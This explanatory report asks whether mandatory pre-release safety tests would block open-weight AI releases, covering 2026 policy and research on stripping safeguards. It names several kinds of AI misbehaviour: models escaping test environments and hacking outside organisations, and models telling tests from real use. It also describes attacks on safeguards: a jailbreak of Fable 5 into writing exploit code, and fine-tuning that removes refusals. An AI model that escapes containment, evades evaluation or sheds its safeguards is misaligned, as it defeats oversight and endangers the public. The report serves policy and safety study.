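# Does a mandatory pre-release safety test for frontier AI models amount to a veto on open-weight releases?

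## Open weights, safety tests and the dispute of 2026

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on machines controlled by its developer or a licensed host, and people can use it only through an app or a programming interface. During 2026, companies and officials in the United States argued over whether the most capable models, open and closed, should have to pass a safety test before release. Critics argue that a mandatory test would act as a veto on open weights. If the examiners find a dangerous ability, the owner of a closed model can promise to monitor users and cut off those who abuse it, but the publisher of an equally capable open model can promise neither. Supporters reply that once the weights are published, a test result can no longer change anything.

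### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large formula that predicts what comes next in a piece of text, and its weights are the numbers in that formula. During training, a program shows the model an example, measures how far its prediction missed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the developer has a file of working weights. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights by its developer's count. The model, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, set off much of the 2026 dispute. A model's weight file contains everything the model has learned, including any refusals its developer has trained into it.

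Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on new examples. It lets people who could never afford to develop a model adapt someone else's. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and gives legal drafting, medical note-taking and under-resourced minority languages as examples of what others fine-tune models for. Developers also fine-tune for safety, using examples meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can then train the model further, toward whatever behavior they choose.

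### One model, released two ways

Moonshot kept Kimi K3 closed for eleven days before releasing its weights. It unveiled the model on 16 July (Fortune, 2026) and at first offered it only through its own service, where it controlled access. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. On 27 July, Moonshot posted the full weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running log of AI releases, noted that seven providers were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's prices.

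Releasing K3's weights changed what Moonshot could do about misuse, though the model itself stayed the same. While K3 ran only on Moonshot's service, the company could have filtered requests and answers, watched for suspicious patterns of use, and closed accounts. These system-level safeguards are not included when someone downloads the weights. Model-level safeguards, such as trained refusals or gaps in knowledge left by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, are part of the weights. From 27 July, anyone who downloaded K3 received only model-level safeguards, which they could try to alter through further training.

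Few people can run K3 at home. Even at half a byte per weight, the file would be about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most users will keep renting access from a hosting company. Those hosts can filter and ban too, though a banned customer can try another host. Moonshot kept one control over the hosts through its licence. As Willison quotes the terms, a company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months must first sign a separate agreement. This requirement binds identifiable businesses but does little to stop someone who already intends to break the law.

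Bengio and colleagues rank the ways of releasing a model by openness. The most closed models are unavailable to outsiders, followed by models offered through chat apps, through programming interfaces, and through interfaces that let customers fine-tune a model while the developer keeps the weights. Models with downloadable weights are more open, and the most open models are published with their training data and code and no restrictions on use. Only these fit the usual meaning of "open source", though newspapers often apply the phrase to open-weight models such as K3.

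Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The operator of a closed model can correct a fault for all users at once, while the publisher of an open model can only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. Closed release is reversible only while the weights stay secret, and they warn that security at some companies may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. As of December 2025, though, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights.

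### What a pre-release test looks for

A pre-release test is an evaluation of dangerous capabilities and safeguards that a developer must complete before making a model available. The proposals of 2026 concentrate on a few dangers. For cyber risks, testers check whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. For biological risks, they check whether it could help someone build a weapon they could not otherwise have built. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. To test for this risk, testers examine what the model does without being asked as well as what it can do on request.

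Some of this work is red-teaming, in which evaluators try to make the model do harm or fail. Another method is the uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and a comparison group attempts it with, say, only the internet. The difference between their results measures how much the model helped. Neither method gives certainty. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which means that evaluators can miss a dangerous ability. If that happens with a closed model, its operator can still tighten the safeguards later.

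A safety test affects a release only if a rule attaches consequences to the result. Such a rule can set a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra duties or a refusal of release begin. Companies already set thresholds for themselves. Anthropic, the American developer of the closed Claude models, has a compliance framework that rates its models in tiers for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, but released the models with additional safeguards.

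Lawmakers can also use a different kind of threshold, usually the amount of computing power used in training, to decide which models need testing. A model may therefore cross that threshold and then turn out to have no dangerous abilities.

### From Amodei's essay to the White House exemption

By the summer of 2026 the US government had begun to examine models before release, with the companies' consent. In April Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities, and had strictly limited who could use it. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. It asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models up to 30 days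 before public release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Miami Herald (2026) reported that the planned tests are cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought this was too little. Later in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to airliners, which are useful to everyone but can kill many people if built or run badly. He wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could "block or deter deployment" if it judged a model's risks unacceptable in light of that assessment. He limited this power to the four risks and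 asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Anthropic (2026) published a longer framework the same month. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend over a billion on AI research. The company was more tentative about the blocking power than its chief executive, and offered legislators a range of options. Amodei's essay does not mention open-weight models, but one of the duties he proposed, strong security to protect a model's weights, presupposes that the developer intends to keep the weights private.

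Kimi K3 brought open weights into the argument a few weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the model came close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, and that the administration was considering action against open models. The options included sanctions on Chinese laboratories that the administration accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* described the two leading closed-model companies as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open weights. It also reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, charged that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

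The industry responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 corporate signatories as of 2 August, including Nvidia, Meta and Amazon. Google and OpenAI held back at first but later signed, while Anthropic never did.

The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one, and let customers keep their data and improvements instead of depending on one supplier. On safety, they argue that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure, whereas many researchers can inspect an open model and repair the flaws they find. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a released model is beyond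 its developer's control and modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories reject prohibition and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", but do not say whether a mandatory test would count as one.

Amodei replied on 27 July, the day K3's weights went online. In a statement published by Anthropic, he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban". He said that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would protect companies like his from competition and would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter control of advanced chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks,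 which are the risks of a model acting against its makers' intentions. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt. He thought that open weights potentially carry more risk than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. He thought testing should determine whether a given model does carry more risk and whether its developer can reduce it. He added that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

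The letter and Amodei's reply conflict less than the accusations around them suggest. The signatories and Amodei all oppose a ban, but they disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and about timing. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants models tested before release, which for an open model means before anyone has been harmed. In his July statement, he neither repeated nor withdrew his June demand that government be able to stop a release, and he did not specify what should happen to an open model that fails.

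On 4 August, White House staff met people from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI to discuss the unpublished rules for the voluntary tests. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* carried a Reuters report, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that the administration would not put open-weight models through the tests. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the exemption extends to Chinese open models and called the decision a setback for Amodei. The decision came just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped secure testing environments and hacked outside organisations.

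Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either. During a 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Under an explicit clause, nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once they are released. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the arrangement depends on companies that want to stay on good terms with the government, and "China doesn't care about that."

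The first federal scheme for testing frontier models examined closed models but not open ones, the reverse of what critics of mandatory testing fear. Five Democratic senators objected the same day. In a letter quoted by CNA, they complained that the most advanced American systems faced opaque, case-by-case restrictions while Chinese alternatives looked cheaper and more predictable to deploy. They asked for a law making testing of American frontier models permanent. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued against any regulatory regime, saying it would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

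The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That same week OpenAI, which had signed the July letter, asked Congress for mandatory national rules that include evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Signing the letter therefore does not prove opposition to testing. In mid-November the federal tests were still voluntary, and Representative Josh Gottheimer was promoting a bill to make reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

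## What makes a test a veto, and which rules would

Critics of mandatory testing fear a de facto veto, meaning a rule that a closed release of a model can satisfy but an open-weight release of the same model cannot, even with every available measure. A rule that would stop both releases may be too strict, but it does not favour closed models over open ones. Whether a rule is a veto can also change with the technology. A rule that demands safeguards that last in published weights, for example, stops being a veto if engineers learn to build them.

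A ban can also keep a model from the public, but it forbids a class of release whatever a test finds. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to guard against the risks. On that description, it would stop both open and closed models.

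A licence is a permission that a developer must obtain before release, and its effect depends on its conditions. New York will have something close to one from 1 January 2027. According to PolicyRisk, a large developer may not develop, deploy or run a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure of its owners and contacts and paying its share of the oversight costs. An open-weight developer can file the disclosure as easily as a closed one, but it could not comply with a licence that required it to cut off abusive users.

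Castro points out in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that developers often release new models within months, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A review that long would ruin closed and open models alike. Delay becomes a de facto veto on open weights only if the review ends for the closed version but never for the open one, because the reviewers are waiting for a safeguard that nobody can supply.

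Open-weight developers can pay compliance costs and still release their models, though they may find the costs harder to recover because other companies can sell access to the same models. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets as it enters the frontier tier.

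### The argument in four premises

The case that a mandatory test amounts to a veto has four premises:

1. Someone has the authority to stop a release, or to delay it indefinitely, because of the test result.
2. Safeguards in downloadable weights do not survive deliberate modification.
3. The test judges the model as a misuser could modify it.
4. Frontier models, judged in this way, exceed the capability threshold.

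If all four hold, the open release fails. The closed release passes only if the examiners also give its developer credit for filters, monitoring and account bans, and find them good enough. Otherwise the closed model fails too, and the rule is strict but not a veto on open releases in particular.

The argument fails if any one premise is false. If the test carries no authority to stop a release, a bad result can embarrass a developer but cannot prevent it from publishing. If safeguards survived modification, an open model could remain protected after release. A test that examined only the model as shipped would pass an open model with well-trained refusals, even if someone could quickly remove them. And a model below the threshold needs no special safeguards, whether it is open or closed.

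Three of the premises concern engineering and test design. The authority to stop a release depends on the law, and the laws and bills of 2026 range from requiring reports to granting the power to forbid a release.

### State laws

California's SB 53, which is already in force, is a disclosure law. It requires a large frontier developer to write and comply with a framework, which Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes as a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Publishing weights counts as deployment because the statutory definition, which CounselStack reproduces, includes making a model available to others for modification. No official decides whether a model may be released. The duty to comply could still stop a release if the developer had chosen, in its framework, not to publish weights above some level of ability, because publishing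 them would then break the law.

New York's legislature passed a stronger rule. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original RAISE Act forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required a yearly third-party audit. The prohibition was still in the Act when the governor first signed it. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes the lawyer Michael Atleson, who called the duty to install safeguards before deployment "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

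A later amendment, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, removed the prohibition, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the original article, according to the New York State Senate text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that developers must now publish a transparency report before or at deployment. They must also disclose safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days.

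The deleted clause was the closest either state came to a veto on open weights. As worded, it would have required developers to judge for themselves whether the risk was reasonable. A closed developer could have cited its monitoring in its defence, but the publisher of an open model would have had no monitoring to cite and would have had to consider what strangers might do to the weights.

The evidence on Illinois SB 315 is indirect. In June, OpenAI published the blueprint that Khan analyses, which proposes a federal law. In it, OpenAI groups the Illinois measure with the California and New York laws and says all three share certain requirements. It then asks Congress to go further by giving a formal role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates models. This suggests Illinois does not provide for a federal test before release either.

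### What federal review did to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The federal scheme of June 2026 also gives nobody the authority to stop a release. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for publishing, releasing or distributing a model. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to be "covered". The scheme's 30 days of voluntary access come before release to other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

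Ten days later, the government forced a closed model off the market by other means. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On the evening of 12 June, the company received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

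Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tried could reproduce that code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Before the launch, the American and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

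Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down. But Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory vetting, also concludes that the directive was not based on a systematic evaluation. Sexton adds that the officials whom the other company alerted had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The suspension therefore does not show that a voluntary test can stop a release, since Fable 5 had already been tested and was on sale.

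To get the model back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. By then the model had been unavailable for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

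A publisher of open weights could not have made this repair, because the classifier is a system-level safeguard. A directive on 12 June also could not have retrieved weights posted three days earlier. If the same directive had arrived before publication, Anthropic could have obeyed it only by withholding the weights, because it could not have stopped foreigners from downloading them.

Export controls could therefore block an open release, as critics fear a mandatory test would, even if no test were required. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of such controls on frontier models. A developer might challenge such an order as a restraint on publication. Castro likens AI models to speech and publishing, for which the United States has long rejected requirements for advance government approval.

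OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a review before its general release. In June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model at first to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told the outlet that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model.

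OpenAI complied, and in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* it announced a preview for a small group of partners at the government's request, but objected to making such a process the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quoted the company calling the preview a "short-term step" towards wider availability. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions.

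General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. That is legally consistent with the executive order, but in practice OpenAI held back a finished model because the government asked it to, less than two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been cooperating since before the Fable directive, so fear of similar treatment cannot be the whole explanation.

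A voluntary review can therefore delay a release, in this case by about two weeks. An open-weight developer could wait that long as easily as OpenAI did and then publish, but it would find the reviewers' advice harder to follow. OpenAI spent several weeks before the preview strengthening protections against repeated misuse and sensitive cyber requests, and planned to continue testing during the preview. An open-weight developer could use that time only to change the weights. There is no evidence yet from an open model, because the White House left open weights out of the tests it later designed.

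### A mandatory test with no power to block

OpenAI's blueprint would make the CAISI evaluation compulsory for the most capable models. Evaluators would measure a model's abilities, examine its safeguards and recommend changes, but they could not approve or block its release. The developer would decide, and would have to publish the findings and its response. Congress would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

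Khan concludes that a test of this kind "is not really a gate". It amounts to a government red team whose findings the developer must publish, with liability for severe harm afterwards. Khan also objects that the deadline weakens the test most when CAISI is busiest, and proposes a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. This is a practical worry given CAISI's budget, which Sexton puts at $15 million and wants raised to at least $100 million.

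The blueprint contains no veto, because an open-weight model could fail this evaluation badly and still be released. A damning public report might deter companies from hosting the model, and the threat of liability might deter its developer from releasing it, but the developer would still decide. The missed deadline matters more for open weights, because copies would already be in circulation if a warning came a month late. Khan notes a further gap in the blueprint's incident-reporting rules, which assume that the developer can see how people use its model and so in effect exempt open models.

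### Bills that would let government stop a release

Two bills from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, go further: the Great American AI Act, released as a discussion draft in June, and the narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Both rely on licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, deployment or internal use. The US House of Representatives' text of *The FRONTIER Act* defines deployment as making a model available in commerce, which seems to cover publishing weights.

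Sexton sees a gap in both measures because neither requires anyone, private or public, to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. Developers need no approval and may release a model if the secretary does nothing. The emergency power could still stop an open model, depending on how the secretary interpreted "imminent". If the word requires signs that someone is preparing an attack, few releases would qualify. But a secretary could also reason that someone will remove the safeguards within days of publication, so the danger is imminent as soon as the developer sets a release date. Under that reading, the secretary could block the open release of a model that would be allowed as a closed service.

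Sexton wants Congress to close this gap with a true pass-or-fail test, which a model must pass before public release. The memo recommends making decisions to block or release models as temporary and reversible as possible. A regulator can reverse a refusal for an open or closed model, but it can reverse permission only for a closed one. An examiner who values reversibility would therefore have a reason to be stricter with open weights, even without hostility to them.

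Anthropic's bill would give the government a narrower power to block models than its chief executive asked for in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft that the company shared privately with members of Congress. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department could act only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and all other agencies would lose any power to suspend it.

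After June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge between the government and its products. The same protection would help an open-weight developer, since the department would have to prove its case about a particular model. But a judge who asked what safeguards would remain after the weights were published could still allow the closed version and stop the open one. The clause on escape presumably refers to a system that breaks out by itself. It needs to be worded carefully to make that clear, because every open-weight model leaves its developer's control on the day of release.

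Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a bill that would give the government a more open-ended power. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) said in September that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning that they must design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. The negotiators had not published any text, and had not decided how far the blocking power would extend or who would run the tests.

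If "reasonable" means the precautions available to a given developer, an open-weight release could meet the duty of care with careful training and thorough testing. If it means the precautions that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI take with their closed services, an open-weight release could never meet that duty.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act already includes a power to stop a model. Article 51 creates a category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in it. Article 53 exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer cannot get it by publishing its weights. In September, Meta still planned to publish the weights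 of Muse Spark 1.2 and had not decided about version 1.3.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. Developers do not need the European Commission's approval before release. But under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and it can fine a developer that does not comply. The power to restrict an open-weight model is effective only before its weights are published.

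The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, comes closer to the critics' argument. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Their safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning for the way they plan to release the model. The code also ends the duty to keep a model's weights secure once the developer has published them, which implies that some systemic-risk models were expected to be open. The developer makes the first judgement about risk, and the Commission can question it later.

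The table sets out who could stop a release under each measure, and what would happen if no decision came.

| Measure | Who can stop a release | Standard | Time limit | If no decision comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody | None | None | Developer may release |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Nobody, on grounds of a model's risk | None | None | Developer may release after filing and paying |
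| Executive order of 2 June | Nobody | None | Up to 30 days' voluntary access | Developer may release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody; CAISI recommends changes | None | Deadline for Congress to set | Developer may release without penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Auditors report within 72 hours | Developer may release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Evaluators report within 72 hours | Developer may release |
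| Senate draft | Government, with a challenge in court | Model judged unsafe | Not settled | Not settled |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Restriction necessary and appropriate | None before release | Developer may release |

Of these measures, only the unfinished Senate draft would let officials hold up a model by failing to answer. Under the others, someone with authority has to act against it. Fable 5's 18-day stoppage, the longest of 2026, came from export-control powers that none of the AI measures had created.

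### The bills after the midterm elections

The November 2026 elections made a binding federal law more likely. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress takes office in January, but it will work with a president whose order disclaims any licensing requirement. Crowell & Moring expect bills on frontier safety but call their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

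Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. This could matter for open weights because a state could then revive the prohibition that New York deleted. OpenAI's blueprint would instead have Congress displace all state laws on frontier risks. Outside Congress, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

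Two other proposals deal directly with modification and control. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would set up a process for testing and verifying models under the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would also prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, putting some of the legal burden on people who strip safeguards from a model. Crowell & Moring also describe an AI Kill Switch Act that Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote. It would require covered companies to "maintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems.

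If Lieu's requirement applied to downloaded copies, it would fit the definition of a de facto veto better than any of the testing bills, because a publisher couldn't shut off copies running on other people's computers, however well the model did on tests.

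## Why fine-tuning removes safeguards

The second premise of the veto argument is that safeguards in published weights do not survive deliberate modification. Most of the evidence for it comes from experiments on trained refusals. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. Developers later train it to refuse harmful requests, using far less data. They train it on such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until a refusal becomes its most likely response. The chemistry and computer code it learned in pretraining remain in the weights.

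Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals because the weight file has no separate, locked part for safety rules. Further training can alter the weights that produce a refusal as easily as any others.

### The experiments of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little retraining it takes to remove a model's safeguards. They worked with Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid service. They tested both models on 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibited. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers with the worst grade.

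Before retraining, the rate of harmful answers was 0.3 percent for Llama and 1.8 percent for GPT-3.5. Retraining on ten harmful examples raised it to 50.0 percent and 88.8 percent. With 50 examples, Llama reached 80.3 percent, and using 100 did not raise the rate further. The training examples did not overlap with the test, so the models were answering harmful requests in general, not just repeating what they had seen. The companies had used thousands or millions of examples to make their models safe, whereas retraining GPT-3.5 on ten examples through OpenAI cost less than 20 cents.

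Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened the models' refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained the models on a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. A business that adapts a model for customer service could therefore accidentally damage its safeguards. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may partly erase the model's safety training, or that training it to be more helpful works against its training to refuse.

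All these figures measure compliance with forbidden requests. A model could receive the worst grade for complying even if its instructions would not have worked.

### Why a few examples are enough

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced the weakness to the opening words of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers also found that safety-trained models and versions without safety training made very different predictions for the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but much more similar ones after that.

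The first few words of an answer largely determined whether the rest was harmful. Forcing the version of Llama without safety training to open with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6 percent to as little as 2.1 percent. When safety-trained models had to continue from the first few tokens of a harmful answer, their rate rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

Ordinary safety training tends to change little more than the opening words of a model's answers. People who write example refusals put the refusal first and have no reason to write an answer that starts to help and then stops. When the developer later rewards good answers, the model already opens with a refusal nearly every time, so it is almost never trained to recover after starting to give a harmful answer. Someone who retrains the model therefore needs to change little more than its opening words. When Qi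 and colleagues repeated the 2023 attack on Llama, harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates to the weights, and to 87.9 percent after six.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers another explanation, based on the amount of training data. It compared training a model towards a later stage of its own development with training it back towards an earlier one, and found that going back was easier for every model and dataset tested. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to the imbalance between the huge body of pretraining text and the small set of safety examples. It also describes the 2024 paper's finding that models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when researchers fine-tuned them on bad ones. Adding more of the same safety training may therefore not make refusals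 last.

Developers can train a model to keep suppressing unsafe text beyond the first few words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens. This helps when a user forces the model to begin its answer with harmful text. The result does not show that refusals would survive fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

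### Measurements on newer models

Safeguards on models newer than Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 have proved no harder to remove. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested models from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families, the largest with 405 billion weights. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning and, on all but the largest model, also by editing the weights directly without training. They then measured the models' knowledge and willingness separately.

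Removing the safeguards barely changed the Llama models' scores on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, which ranged from about 55 percent for the smallest model to 85 percent for the largest. But compliance with dangerous requests rose from under 5 percent for most of the original models to as much as 95 percent for the versions without safeguards.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimated how much dangerous help a user could get by multiplying a model's score on knowledge questions by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. A model that knows 80 percent of the answers but complies with 5 percent of requests scores 0.04. If it complies with 90 percent, it scores 0.72. They call the difference between the versions with and without safeguards the safety gap. The gap widened as models grew, because a larger model has more knowledge to reveal once it stops refusing.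 The measure is rough, since the knowledge questions were harmless and a model might do worse on real weapons problems.

Removing safeguards can also damage a model. In the same tests, fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, though the drop was smaller for larger models. The direct edits barely lowered scores.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. It counted only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, tampering could produce models that agreed to every request but were much less capable. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 59 percent to 18 percent on the general test.

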